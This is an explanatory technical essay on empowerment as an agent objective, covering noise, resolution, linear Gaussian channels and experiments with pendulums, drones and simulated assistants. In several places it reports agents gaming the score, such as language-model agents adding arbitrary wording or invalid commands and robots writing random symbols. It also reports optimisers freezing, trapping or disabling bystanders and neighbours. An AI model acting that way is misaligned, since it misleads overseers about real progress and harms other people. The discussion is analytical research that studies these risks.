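Paraphrasing is outside the agent's control only when someone else does it. Many language-model agents work in a growing transcript that includes their own messages. If the transcript counts as the state, the agent can control some of the state's detail through its choice of words, and capacity itself rises. This argument follows from the definition, and Song and colleagues did not test it.

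Suppose an agent has four moves that lead to four different cells, and the record describes each result with one of 100 sentences, giving 400 possible strings. If a random paraphraser picks the wording, the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. If the agent picks the wording, it can produce any of the 400 strings, and its empowerment is 8.64 bits. An agent that cannot move but can still choose the wording has 6.64 bits.

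As messages get longer, the choice of wording soon adds more to empowerment than everything else the agent can do. A 20-word message with two acceptable choices for each word adds 20 bits, while the ability to produce any of the 81 Hanoi configurations at will adds only 6.34. As with the dial, the ranking of states stays the same if the agent can write equally freely everywhere. If it can't, a sealed cell with a notebook has higher empowerment than an open field without one.

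More data would not remove these bits, since they are not an estimation error. A better embedding might not remove them either. Random wording drops out in training because it doesn't help match an action to what follows, but wording the agent chose is strong evidence of what the agent did, so training favors keeping it. An embedding model that ignored style from the start might discard some of this wording, though it would probably still distinguish messages about different things.

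On-policy mutual information rises only if the agent varies its wording in ways that its situation doesn't determine. A model that always writes the same sentence in the same state adds nothing. Models can vary their output in this way without being rewarded for it, as Song and colleagues found when they applied EELMA to three sizes of Qwen2.5 in simulated customer service. On airline tasks, the scores rose with model size from 0.59 to 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as the models' rewards. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, the scores fell with size. The smaller models had invented varied invalid commands, which produced varied error messages. Because the commands determined the messages, the agents had a kind of influence, though it didn't help the customer.

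An agent trained to raise its score would have reason to seek out such situations. Belikov considers a robot rewarded for mutual information between its actions and the later state, and concludes that it might learn to write random symbols in a notebook. Two agents that answer each other predictably could also earn high rewards by exchanging arbitrary messages. Song and colleagues call training language-model agents on EELMA's score a promising direction, but warn that optimising empowerment can encourage agents to game the metric.

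A designer can leave the agent's messages out of the state and record only the board, the web page or the customer's account. This works for the two games, where the messages are separate from the board. It's much harder for an agent that writes software, because the text it produces is also the thing it is supposed to control. Renaming a variable and fixing a bug both change the file, so a designer who wants to record only the bug fix has to judge which differences matter.

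## A pendulum with continuous states: resolution sets the scale

The Tower of Hanoi has 81 configurations, regardless of how we describe them. A pendulum has infinitely many states because its angle and speed can take any value within a range. Two swings that end a billionth of a degree apart end in different states, so someone has to decide whether to count that difference.

Capacity is infinite if every difference between positions counts, however small. Suppose an agent can turn a dial to any position between 0 and 1, and a perfect sensor then reads the position. If the sensor reports three decimal places, the agent can produce about 1,000 readings and has about 10 bits of empowerment. Each further decimal place adds 3.32 bits, so capacity grows without limit as decimal places are added. At three decimal places, a dial that turns only a hundredth as far gives the agent about 6.64 fewer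 bits. With unlimited precision, both dials have infinite capacity, so the measure can't rank them.

The formula for mutual information leads to the same result. For continuous variables, it uses differential entropy, which is an integral over a probability density and can be negative. *C-STEP* points out that this entropy is minus infinity when the action fixes the next state exactly. Subtracting it from the entropy of the outcome gives an infinite capacity.

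Empowerment stays finite if the agent has a finite list of actions. But without noise, different action sequences almost always end in slightly different states, so the empowerment map is as flat as it was with the complete action log. Every method for continuous states therefore assumes some noise or a limited resolution. A real robot's motors and sensors are already noisy, but a simulation often has no noise, so the programmer has to add it.

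### Noise added by hand

Jung, Polani and Stone did this in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. One of their tasks was a simulated pendulum, one metre long with a mass of one kilogram and a motor at its pivot. The motor's greatest torque is 5 newton-metres, about half of what it would need to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it has to swing the pendulum back and forth to get it upright. The agent chooses among five torques, each lasting 0.2 seconds. A three-step horizon gives 125 sequences, so empowerment can't exceed 6.97 bits.

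For each sequence, they simulated the final angle and speed and added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 to both, which is a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) for the angle and 0.1 radians per second for the speed. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm uses a score for every sequence. With continuous states, the sum over outcomes in that score becomes an integral with no simple solution, so they estimated it by drawing 200 random outcomes for each sequence and averaging log₂[p(s′|a)/q(s′)] over them. At every step, the agent calculated where each of the five torques would take it and applied the one that led to the highest empowerment.

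The agent swung the pendulum up from the hanging position and balanced it. Its path nearly matched the one Jung and colleagues computed for an agent with the explicit goal of getting upright as fast as possible. When the agent also had to learn the pendulum's dynamics, it settled into this behaviour within three episodes. A standard learning algorithm with an explicit objective took 23 to 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states, but it eventually scored somewhat better on that objective.

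A small-angle calculation that ignores friction shows why the upright position scores well. A torque of 2.5 newton-metres during the first step shifts the final angle by 0.37 radians if the pendulum is upright, but by only 0.16 radians if it is hanging. The shifts differ because gravity amplifies a push near the top and pulls the pendulum back near the bottom. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the larger shift is easy to detect, but the smaller one often isn't.

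Jung and colleagues chose the noise by trial and error, separately for each task. Too little noise leaves the map almost flat, while too much makes the outcomes overlap until the agent can't tell its actions apart. They don't report how the pendulum behaves at other noise levels, so we can't tell how wide the workable range is.

Using too few samples causes a different kind of error. In another task, where the agent had to keep a bicycle upright, an agent using few samples recovered when the bicycle was tipping at 20 degrees per second to one side but fell when it was tipping equally fast to the other. With more samples, it recovered in both cases, but adding samples doesn't help in choosing the noise level.

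### Finer resolution favours more dimensions

Changing the resolution can add more bits of empowerment to one state than to another, and so reverse their order. Suppose the agent controls one quantity over a range of 100 units in state A, and two independent quantities over a range of 8 units each in state B. Resolution is the smallest difference that can be distinguished given the noise or measurement, so dividing each range by the resolution gives a rough count of the outcomes for each quantity.

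| Resolution | State A: one range of 100 | State B: two ranges of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 outcomes, 6.64 bits | 64 outcomes, 6 bits |
| 0.64 | 156 outcomes, 7.29 bits | 156 outcomes, 7.29 bits |
| 0.1 | 1,000 outcomes, 9.97 bits | 6,400 outcomes, 12.64 bits |
| 0.01 | 10,000 outcomes, 13.29 bits | 640,000 outcomes, 19.29 bits |

Halving the resolution figure adds one bit for every dimension the agent controls, which is one bit in state A and two in state B. State A has more empowerment when the resolution is coarser than 0.64, and state B has more when it is finer. A longer range for A would only move this crossover, so even with a range of a million units, A would have less empowerment than B once the resolution was finer than 0.000064.

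An agent that maximises empowerment at a very fine resolution will therefore seek places where it can affect many things independently, even if it can barely move any of them. At a resolution of 0.001, it would choose to control three knobs, each with a range of one unit (29.9 bits), rather than be able to travel anywhere along a track 100,000 units long (26.6 bits). Whether this is sensible depends on whether differences of a thousandth of a unit matter to anyone.

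Changing the units of one coordinate has a similar effect if the noise value isn't converted too. Suppose all the ranges are in metres and the resolution is 1 metre, so A has 6.64 bits and B has 6. If someone then records B's second quantity in centimetres but leaves its resolution at 1, its range becomes 800, and B appears to have 6,400 outcomes and 12.64 bits. B now ranks above A, although nothing physical has changed. Converting the resolution as well, to 100 centimetres, returns B to 6 bits.

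In the pendulum task, the noise variance was 0.01 for both the angle in radians and the speed in radians per second. This treats an angle error of 0.1 radians as equivalent to a speed error of 0.1 radians per second, which is a substantive assumption about the sensor. Recording the angle in degrees while keeping the variance at 0.01 would make the assumed angle sensor 57 times more precise.

### The linear Gaussian channel

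Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, replaced sampling with a formula that handles continuous actions. They assume that, for small enough actions, the final state depends on the actions linearly:

S = TA + Z,

where A is the list of actions, T is a matrix that gives the effect of each action on each coordinate of the final state, and Z is Gaussian noise. They leave out a constant, the state the system would reach without any action, because it carries no information about the action.

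Even with noise, this channel has infinite capacity if the actions can be arbitrarily large, since the agent could always push hard enough to make its choices distinguishable. Salge and colleagues therefore limit the average of the squared actions, summed over the sequence, to a value P. They call this a power limit, following radio engineering, though it needn't be power in the physical sense. The calculation then has five steps:

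1. Find the matrix T for the current state, either from the equations of motion or by fitting it to recorded actions and outcomes.
2. Divide each coordinate of the final state by the standard deviation of its noise, so that the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate. This rescaling doesn't change the mutual information.
3. Apply a singular-value decomposition to the rescaled matrix. It finds combinations of actions that each move the final state in a separate direction, at right angles to the others, and gives the gain g of each, meaning how far a unit of action moves the state. The problem has now split into independent one-dimensional channels.
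4. Divide the power P among these channels in the way that gives the highest total capacity.
5. Add up the capacities: C = Σ ½ log₂(1 + Pᵢgᵢ²/N), where Pᵢ is the power given to channel i and N is the noise variance, which is 1 after the rescaling.

When the signal is much stronger than the noise, each term is close to log₂(g√P/√N). The ratio inside the logarithm is again a range, g√P, divided by a resolution, √N.

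Salge and colleagues print the formula with g instead of g². The square is correct, because a gain of 3 triples every movement and so multiplies its variance by nine. If their program also left out the square, the values they report in bits are wrong, though the states would still be ranked correctly whenever only the strongest channel gets any power.

Step 4 uses water-filling. Channel i needs power N/gᵢ² to match its noise, so weaker channels need more. The best allocation gives each channel the power μ − N/gᵢ², or none if this is negative, with the level μ set so that the total is P. The name comes from pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor, where the deepest part fills first. An agent with little power puts all of it into its strongest channel, and one with more power spreads it over several.

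This can change the ranking of states. The table below compares two states at a noise variance of 1. The lopsided state has gains of 3 and 0.5, and the even state has two gains of 2.

| Power limit | Lopsided state | Even state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.23 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 1.25 | 1.81 bits | 1.81 bits |
| 10 | 3.40 bits | 4.39 bits |

In the lopsided state, the weak channel gets no power until the power limit exceeds 3.89. Only the ratio of power to noise matters, so cutting the noise variance to a twentieth would reverse the order, just as raising the power from 0.5 to 10 does.

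The effect of the power limit depends on units too. In the bicycle task, the rider can shift sideways by up to 0.02 metres or turn the handlebars with a torque of up to 2 newton-metres. Under a limit on the sum of squares, a full shift would use a ten-thousandth of the power of a full turn. If the shift were recorded in millimetres, it would use a hundred times as much power as the turn. Discrete action sets don't need a power limit, but the choice of actions causes other problems, as the control panel below illustrates.

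### What happened to the pendulum

Salge and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated pendulum that started out hanging at rest. They used four time steps and a noise variance of 1. A hundred times per simulated second, the program considered a range of pushes, predicted where each would take the pendulum if it lasted half a second, and applied the one that led to the highest empowerment. The pendulum swung higher and higher, slowed as it approached the top and came to rest there.

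In the map for this run, empowerment ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 bits. Even in the best state, the agent had much less than one reliable yes-or-no choice, but it still balanced the pendulum because it only uses how states rank by empowerment. A full map for more than two steps took days with the sampling method and less than a second with the new method's formula.

They then varied the power limit and the length of the time step, both from 0.1 to 1.5. At every power level, at least one step length brought the pendulum to rest at the top. At other settings it kept swinging or never left the bottom. With very short steps, the agent tended to push the pendulum up until gravity balanced the motor and then get stuck there. With long steps, the linear approximation became poor.

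Salge and colleagues didn't vary the noise, but changing the power has the same effect on the map, since only the ratio of power to noise matters. But the power limit also set how hard the motor could push, so the experiment changed the physical system as well as the map. With steps of 0.7 seconds, more power produced a new ridge of high empowerment around the hanging position, and the pendulum stayed there. They attribute this to power shifting from one channel to two. They also noticed that the ridge appeared at about the point where the motor became strong enough to lift the pendulum without swinging it, and suspected it might reflect a real change in the system.

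It may partly be an error of the approximation. For a one-metre pendulum and steps of 0.7 seconds, the three-step matrix in their paper has gains of 4.31 and 0.35 in the upright position and 2.96 and 0.72 in the hanging position. With a noise variance of 1, the upright position has the higher capacity up to a power limit of about 12.9, and the hanging position does beyond that. But this matrix holds the pendulum's speed and the pull of gravity constant during each step, and in 0.7 seconds such a pendulum completes about a third of its full back-and-forth swing. If we solve the small-angle equations exactly for the same three pushes, the upright position has the higher capacity at every power level. Long time steps can therefore reverse a ranking by themselves, though this doesn't settle what caused the ridge in their four-step maps.

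Fitting the matrix to data can also introduce errors. When Salge and colleagues fitted it to 625 evenly spaced combinations of pushes, the map closely resembled the one from the equations. With 625 random combinations, the map was noisy, and the pendulum left the bottom but usually failed to balance.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, train neural networks to find the matrix from recorded movements or camera images. They treat balancing upright as a sign of a good empowerment estimate. This is a reasonable check on how the estimate ranks the states, but a weak check on the number of bits, since a pendulum can balance using a map that never exceeds 0.33. An accurate estimate could also fail the test if empowerment isn't highest at the upright position for the chosen horizon and noise.

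### Can the noise be left out?

Daubt and Redder argue in *C-STEP* that the noise level doesn't affect the ranking as long as it is the same in every state. They work with deterministic robots and replace capacity with the logarithm of the volume of states that a robot can reach within a fixed time without colliding.

Let g(s,a) be the outcome of action a in state s, and add Gaussian noise W with standard deviation ε. Once the action is known, only the noise is uncertain, so the entropy of the outcome given the action is log₂(ε√(2πe)) in every state. Capacity is the largest possible entropy of the outcome minus this constant, so the constant doesn't affect which state has the highest capacity. The entropy of the outcome is largest when the outcomes are spread evenly over the region the robot can reach, and it then equals the logarithm of that region's volume.

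The constant drops out however large the noise. But the outcome in the remaining term is g(s,a) + W, and Daubt and Redder omit the noise W in their appendix. This hardly matters if the noise is small compared with the reachable region in every direction, because the noise then only blurs the region's edges. Otherwise, the remaining term depends on the noise, possibly by different amounts in different states.

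States A and B show how this can fail. The outcomes of state A form a line in the plane of the two quantities. A line has zero area, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the volume measure ranks B above A at every noise level. Yet A has the higher capacity whenever the resolution is coarser than 0.64.

The ranking can still depend on resolution when both states have the same number of controllable dimensions. Suppose that in state A the agent can also control the second quantity, but only over a range of 0.5. Its outcomes now form a strip with an area of 50, against 64 for state B, so B still ranks higher by volume. At a resolution of 0.1, B also has more distinguishable outcomes, with 6,400 against 5,000 for A. At a resolution of 1, the sensor can't distinguish positions across the strip, but it can still distinguish about 100 along it, so A ranks above B, which has only 64. The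 argument therefore holds only if every state has the same number of controllable dimensions and the noise is small compared with the reachable range in the narrowest direction. The noise must also be the same in every state, which isn't true for the unpredictable neighbour in the next section.

When these conditions hold, the volume measure has the advantage that changing a coordinate's units doesn't change the ranking of states. For example, recording one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every volume by 100, which adds the same amount to every logarithm.

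When Daubt and Redder use the measure in training, they multiply a reward for approaching the target by log(c × volume), where the designer chooses the coefficient c. The reward is positive only where the reachable volume exceeds 1/c, so a smaller c makes the robot more cautious. The right value of c therefore also depends on the units of volume.

They tested this on a simulated drone that had to get past an obstacle whose width and position changed between episodes. For each state, their program simulated 150 one-second flights and estimated the volume of the final positions. It recorded only positions, although the theory covers the whole state, including velocity. This makes states easier to compare, because the drone can usually move in the same number of spatial directions everywhere.

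| Training reward | Successful flights out of 100 | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 82 | 6.56 seconds |
| With volume, c = 10 | 89 | 6.91 seconds |
| With volume, c = 1 | 92 | 7.77 seconds |
| With volume, c = 0.5 | 99 | 7.63 seconds |

With c = 1, the drone also spent 73 per cent less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle. These results suggest that reachable volume is a useful signal for avoiding collisions. Daubt and Redder acknowledge that they didn't compare it with other leading methods or run significance tests. They also didn't vary the noise, so the experiment doesn't test their argument that it can be left out.

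### Choosing the sensor and its noise

Leaving out a coordinate also changes the map. Salge and colleagues computed one-step maps of the pendulum with 36 bins for the angle and varying numbers for the speed. When they ignored speed, the map was a simple wave. With two speed bins, one for each direction of movement, more structure appeared, and with 20 the map resembled the one from the sampling method. They point out that a coarse map isn't necessarily a bad approximation. If a robot's speed sensor has only two readings, the two-bin map may be closer to that robot's actual empowerment than one that assumes a continuous sensor.

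Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) make these choices explicit in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. Each agent has a power limit, a sensor noise level and a sensor matrix that selects which parts of its future state count. They use the linear Gaussian formula, with the gains correctly squared. Other agents' actions also affect an agent's sensor readings, and the agent treats them as additional noise. The program applies water-filling to one agent after another until none can raise its own empowerment by redistributing its power.

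In their experiments, each agent's sensor records only an angle. A single agent therefore has only one channel, with capacity ½ log₂(1 + Pg²/N). States with higher gain g have higher capacity at any power P and noise N, so the reversals described above can't occur. If the sensor also records speed, there can be two channels, and the order of states can again depend on the noise. With several agents, the order can depend on the noise even if each sensor records only one coordinate, because the interference between agents differs from state to state.

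Their first experiment linked the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. When each agent maximised its own empowerment and one had a much stronger motor, the stronger one tended to hold its pendulum upright and keep the other from rising. When their motors were similar, both pendulums could reach the top together. Shah and colleagues then had one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. With this help, the other agent could get upright with motors that had been too weak before.

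The second experiment uses a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. Without further control, they all end up heading the same way. When each agent also steered to maximise its empowerment over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner, agents tried to keep open as many different future views of their neighbours as possible, and that flock stayed together and aligned.

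Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice of sensor matters. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the earlier agents differed in other ways too. They chose from a few discrete actions and counted possible views instead of computing a capacity. A more direct test would change only the sensor matrix, for example by letting the agents record their positions as well as their headings.

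## An unpredictable neighbour: noise that differs between states

The simulated pendulum had the same amount of noise in every state, but in many settings the noise depends on where the agent is. A walker on an empty pavement ends up where she means to, while in a crowd where she ends up also depends on what other people do. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) extended the linear Gaussian formula to such cases. In its simulation, an agent that maximised its empowerment mostly kept away from a neighbour whose movements it couldn't predict.

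The world is a flat plane with two round agents, each with a radius of 0.15 metres. At every one-second step, the first agent turns by up to 45 degrees either way and then accelerates in its new direction at 0.03 metres per second squared. It can't coast or brake. Friction removes 5 per cent of its speed per step, and agents that collide bounce apart. The record consists of four numbers, which give the first agent's position and velocity after four steps.

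### How the covariance enters the capacity

Instead of using a preset noise level, the program works out the noise separately for each starting state:

1. Limit each turn to five values, which gives 625 sequences of four turns, and simulate each sequence ten times from the same start.
2. From these 6,250 runs, compute the covariances of all eight variables. K_AA holds the covariances among the turns, K_SS those among the final readings, and K_SA those between readings and turns (K_AS is the same block transposed).
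3. Find the linear effect of the turns on the readings, T = K_SA K_AA⁻¹.
4. Treat all variation that this linear effect leaves unexplained as noise, with covariance K_SS − K_SA K_AA⁻¹ K_AS.
5. Rotate and rescale the readings so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction, then apply the singular-value decomposition and water-filling as before.

To illustrate step 4, suppose there is one turn with variance 1 and one reading with variance 5, and their covariance is 2. The turn explains 2²/1 = 4 units of the reading's variance, which leaves 1 unit of noise. With a power limit of 1, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 4/1), or 1.16 bits. If a neighbour's random movements raise the reading's variance to 8 without changing the covariance, the noise rises to 4 units and the capacity falls to 0.5 bits.

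The paper prints the formulas in steps 3 and 4 with K_AA and K_SS swapped. With four turns and four readings, both blocks have the same size, so a program with this mistake would still run but give wrong values. The capacity formula also omits the square on the gain, as does the one in the pendulum paper.

The formula in step 4 counts nonlinearity as noise, along with randomness. Four turns of 45 degrees can point the agent backwards, so its final position isn't a linear function of its turns. Counting this curvature as noise keeps the capacity finite in open space, where nothing random happens.

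### Three neighbours

Salge and colleagues mapped the first agent's empowerment over a square two metres wide. This agent always started out heading north-east at 0.03 metres per second. The second agent started half a metre north and half a metre east of the centre, facing south-west. In one version, it turned at random at every step. In another, it moved straight ahead at the same starting speed, and the first agent's model included this motion. In the third, it was a fixed obstacle.

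The results appear as colour maps on a scale from 5 to 10, without figures for individual states. Empowerment was the same in all states from which no sequence of turns could lead to a collision. South-west of the neighbour, where some sequences led to a collision and others didn't, empowerment fell substantially if the neighbour moved at random, much less if it moved straight ahead, and only slightly if it was fixed. So empowerment fell mainly because the collision was unpredictable.

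Some collisions even raised empowerment. When the two agents started overlapping, the simulated bounce flung them apart, and the extra speed let the first agent reach a wider range of places. Salge and colleagues compare this to starting a bicycle ride at the top of a hill. The gain was smaller with the random neighbour because the agent couldn't predict as well where the bounce would take it.

They then let the agent steer by the same rule as the pendulum, taking whichever of five turns led to the highest empowerment. Most of its paths ran into the neighbour that moved straight ahead, but only three ran into the random one. Nobody had programmed the agent to avoid collisions, and it didn't avoid them in general. Salge and colleagues say that an explicit obstacle-avoidance algorithm would do better if that were the goal. A designer could also alter the agent's model so that every collision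 appears to break its motors, which would make the agent keep clear of both neighbours.

What counts as noise depends on the agent's model. A neighbour who follows a strict timetable is noise to an agent that doesn't know the timetable. Salge and colleagues speculate that avoiding such a neighbour preserves empowerment in the short run, while spending time with it and learning its habits might raise empowerment later. Their agent couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't test this.

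### A screen of random images

Designers often want lower scores for places where noise obscures the effects of the agent's actions. The usual example is a television that shows random images. If the images don't depend on what the agent does, they are uncontrolled detail and add nothing to its empowerment, however varied they are.

Some curiosity rewards have the opposite effect. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) rewarded agents for reaching observations they had predicted badly. This worked surprisingly well in many video games, where bad predictions usually mean the agent has found something new. But random images never become predictable, so an agent can keep earning this reward by looking at them. In a test world described in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half the cells show 200 random black or white pixels that change on every visit. Even a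 perfect model of this world has a typical prediction error of about 7.07 in those cells.

One remedy is to predict only the features of the scene that the agent can affect. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this fails when the agent holds a remote control that triggers random images on a television. Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze and showed that an agent can reward itself by changing the images without making progress. Other curiosity rewards depend on how much the prediction error shrinks with practice, which avoids the problem in principle because errors about random images don't shrink.

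A remote control with one button gives the agent a little empowerment. Suppose that pressing the button shows one of 1,000 images at random, and not pressing it leaves the current image on the screen. A reward equal to the surprise of the image, −log₂ of its probability, would be 9.97 bits for every press, even for an agent that knows exactly how the television works. Empowerment is only 0.99 bits, because the agent controls just whether the image changes. If the remote could select any of the 1,000 images, empowerment would be 9.97 bits, and an agent that maximises it would have a strong reason to stay near the remote.

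Empowerment ignores random screens, but that doesn't make it a good guide to exploration. In their review, Salge and colleagues call it a complement to curiosity, because an agent that already has high empowerment has no reason to learn about the rest of its surroundings.

### Children, adults and star machines

People also seem to distinguish variety they can control from variety they can't. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines on a screen. Each machine had small, medium and large slots, and when a star was dropped into a slot, the machine turned it into another star. One machine always made stars of the same size, another made stars that matched the size of the slot, and the third made stars of random size. After nine demonstrations of each machine, participants had to make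 new things with the machines and then choose a machine to keep.

The table shows which machine they chose to keep for "work to make new things". The capacities are illustrative, calculated with the slot as the action and the star's size as the outcome.

| Machine | Capacity | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size from every slot | 0 bits | 31% | 18% |
| Size matches the slot | 1.58 bits | 49% | 75% |
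| Random size | 0 bits | 20% | 7% |

The paper reports that 66.7 per cent of adults chose the random machine, which is impossible if 75 per cent chose another one. A share of 6.67 per cent fits the paper's test statistic. Subtracting the shares for the other machines from 100 per cent gives the shares for the first machine.

Participants also had to make an extra-small star using a new slot added to each machine. The correct slot was on the machine whose stars matched its slots, and 46 per cent of children and 81 per cent of adults chose it, against 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine let people control the size of the star while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. To make things bigger, 73 per cent of children and 80 per cent of adults chose the machine that controlled size. To make things brighter, 71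 per cent of children and 88 per cent of adults chose the machine that controlled brightness.

Yiu and colleagues conclude that even children use gains in empowerment to help them work out how things cause each other. The studies show clearly that people notice which differences they can control. They are weaker evidence that people seek control for its own sake, because most of the tasks came with a goal, and a random machine is little use for almost any goal. Both machines in the second study have a capacity of 1.58 bits, so people could choose between them only by the goal. When asked which machine to keep for play, the children in the first study had no clear favourite. Adults still preferred the controllable, varied machine, but both groups chose the random one more often for play than for work.

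The adults also distinguished between two machines with equal capacity. One always made a star of the same size, while the other made stars of random sizes. For work, the adults chose the first machine almost three times as often as the second. Neither lets the user choose the size, but someone who wants the size the first machine makes can rely on it.

### Ten unreliable levers

Capacity can also rank an unreliable set of controls above a reliable one. Suppose a panel has ten levers, each with two positions, and each lever ends up in the position the agent chose 89 per cent of the time. Failures are independent. One such lever has a capacity of

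1 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89 + 0.11 log₂ 0.11 = 0.50 bits,

so the panel has 5 bits. A panel with four perfect levers has 4 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment would choose the ten levers, although all ten obey together only 31 per cent of the time (0.89¹⁰). The ten levers keep their lead until the reliability of each falls to about 85.4 per cent, when all ten obey together only 21 per cent of the time.

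Like the capacity of the house with the sticking door, the 5 bits are an average rate over long runs of coded use. CircuitBread's *Noisy Channel Coding Theorem* gives Shannon's result that the probability of error approaches zero only as the codes get longer. A receiver also has to know the code and correct the errors, and most actions have no such receiver. If the levers set the combination of a lock, for example, the lock can't correct a wrong setting.

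So whether the higher score is misleading depends on what the levers do. If each lever switches a separate lamp, the agent sets 8.9 of the ten lamps correctly on average, and partial control of ten lamps may well be worth more than full control of four. If the levers work only in combination, the four perfect levers are better for any task that needs no more than four levers.

Claude Shannon's *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956) defined a strict alternative, zero-error capacity, which is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit with no chance of error. It depends on a graph with a point for each input and a line between any two inputs that can produce the same output. *On Zero Error Capacity of Nearest Neighbor Error Channels with Multilevel Alphabet* (2017) calls this the confusion graph. In a single use of the channel, the sender can safely use any set of inputs with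 no lines between them, and the logarithm of the size of the largest such set gives the number of bits. For repeated use, each point is a whole sequence of inputs, and dividing the logarithm by the sequence length gives the rate. Zero-error capacity is the highest rate that any length allows.

Because every lever might fail, any setting of the ten levers can lead to any outcome. The graph therefore joins every pair of points, and zero-error capacity is 0 bits. In the house with the sticking door, only the actions for the third and fourth rooms can lead to the same place. The agent can use three actions whose outcomes never overlap, so zero-error capacity is log₂ 3 bits.

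| Controls | Capacity | Zero-error capacity | Chance that one attempt gives exactly the chosen result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four perfect levers | 4 bits | 4 bits | 100% |
| Ten levers, each 89% reliable | 5.00 bits | 0 bits | 31% |
| Ten levers, each 99.9% reliable | 9.89 bits | 0 bits | 99% |
| House with the sticking door | 1.70 bits | 1.58 bits | 50% for the fourth room, 100% for the others |

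Zero-error capacity is too strict for most purposes, as the third row shows. It gives a lever that fails once in a thousand attempts the same score as a lever that does nothing. With Gaussian noise, every action could lead to any outcome, so zero-error capacity is zero in every state and the map is flat again.

Zero-error capacity can also depend on repeated use. Suppose a dial has five positions in a ring and sometimes slips one position clockwise. In a single turn, the agent can safely choose between only two positions, which gives 1 bit. Over two turns, it can choose among five pairs of positions that remain distinguishable despite any slips, which gives 1.16 bits per turn. *Advances in the Shannon Capacity of Graphs* (2025) reports that a sender who can choose between two channels at each use may have more safe choices than the two channels' totals combined.

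According to *On the Semi-Decidability of Remote State Estimation and Stabilization* (2021), zero-error capacity matters in several problems of control theory. A measure between the two extremes would suit ordinary choices better, giving more weight to outcomes the agent can bring about more reliably. Goal-attainment power, described in a later section, has an adjustable parameter for this.

### Removing the noise at its source

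An agent that maximises empowerment can avoid an unpredictable neighbour, as in the simulation, or make the neighbour predictable. Suppose a neighbour walks into one of four rooms at random, just as the agent sets off for one of them. If they choose the same room, the agent can't get in and ends up back in the hall. This happens a quarter of the time, so the agent's empowerment is ¾ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

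If the neighbour announces its room in advance, the agent's empowerment rises to 2 bits. Three actions lead to free rooms, and the fourth reliably leads back to the hall, which also counts as an outcome. Locking the neighbour in one of the rooms gives 2 bits for the same reason, and evicting it also gives 2 bits. The measure has the same value whether the neighbour shares its plans or can no longer make any, so an optimiser would choose whichever option was easiest to bring about.

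This follows from the definition, but experiments so far give only indirect evidence that trained agents would do it. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents that suppressed unpredictable movement, but with a different objective, which rewarded them for keeping their beliefs about the world certain and unchanging. In a world with an empty room and a room full of moving particles, the agent looked for the particles and froze them. In a shooting game, it looked for monsters and shot them. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with this objective would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that such an agent might trap or destroy living things. This is an inference, because their experiments involved no other learning agents.

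They also trained an agent to maximise empowerment, using Zhao and colleagues' method of estimating it from an image. The agent looked at the moving objects slightly more often than one acting at random, but it didn't learn to control them. This may be because the estimate used only what the agent could currently see.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that served one user on a 5-by-5 grid while a bystander pursued its own goals. The assistant could move any box and, in one condition, freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues measured how often the on-policy mutual information between the bystander's actions and later states was lower than it was with an assistant that acted at random.

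| Assistant's abilities | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move any box | 31% of 100 layouts | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Letting the assistant freeze the bystander made things much worse under goal inference but not under empowerment maximisation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. They think the empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

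That explanation is doubtful, because expecting noise doesn't remove it from the channel. Salge and colleagues' agent also assumed that its neighbour moved at random, and kept away for that reason. A more likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues' estimate recorded only the user's own position, which the bystander's movements may seldom have changed. If so, the assistant had little to gain from freezing the bystander, and the result might not hold where people often get in each other's way.

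A further test used an assistant trained to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the new objective increased it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached its goals less often with the new objective.

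## A control panel with redundant buttons: how actions are defined

So far the record and the noise have changed while the actions stayed fixed. To change the actions, imagine a panel whose buttons move a marker along a rail. "Left" moves it one place left, "right" moves it one place right, and the record shows where it ends up. A button is either pressed or not, so the units and power limits that mattered for the pendulum don't apply. With one button of each kind, a single press gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment.

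Suppose an electrician adds two more left buttons, wired to the same motor. The panel now has four buttons, but a press still has only two possible results, so capacity remains 1 bit. If an agent presses all four buttons equally often, however, the marker moves left three times out of four, and the mutual information between button and result falls to 0.81 bits.

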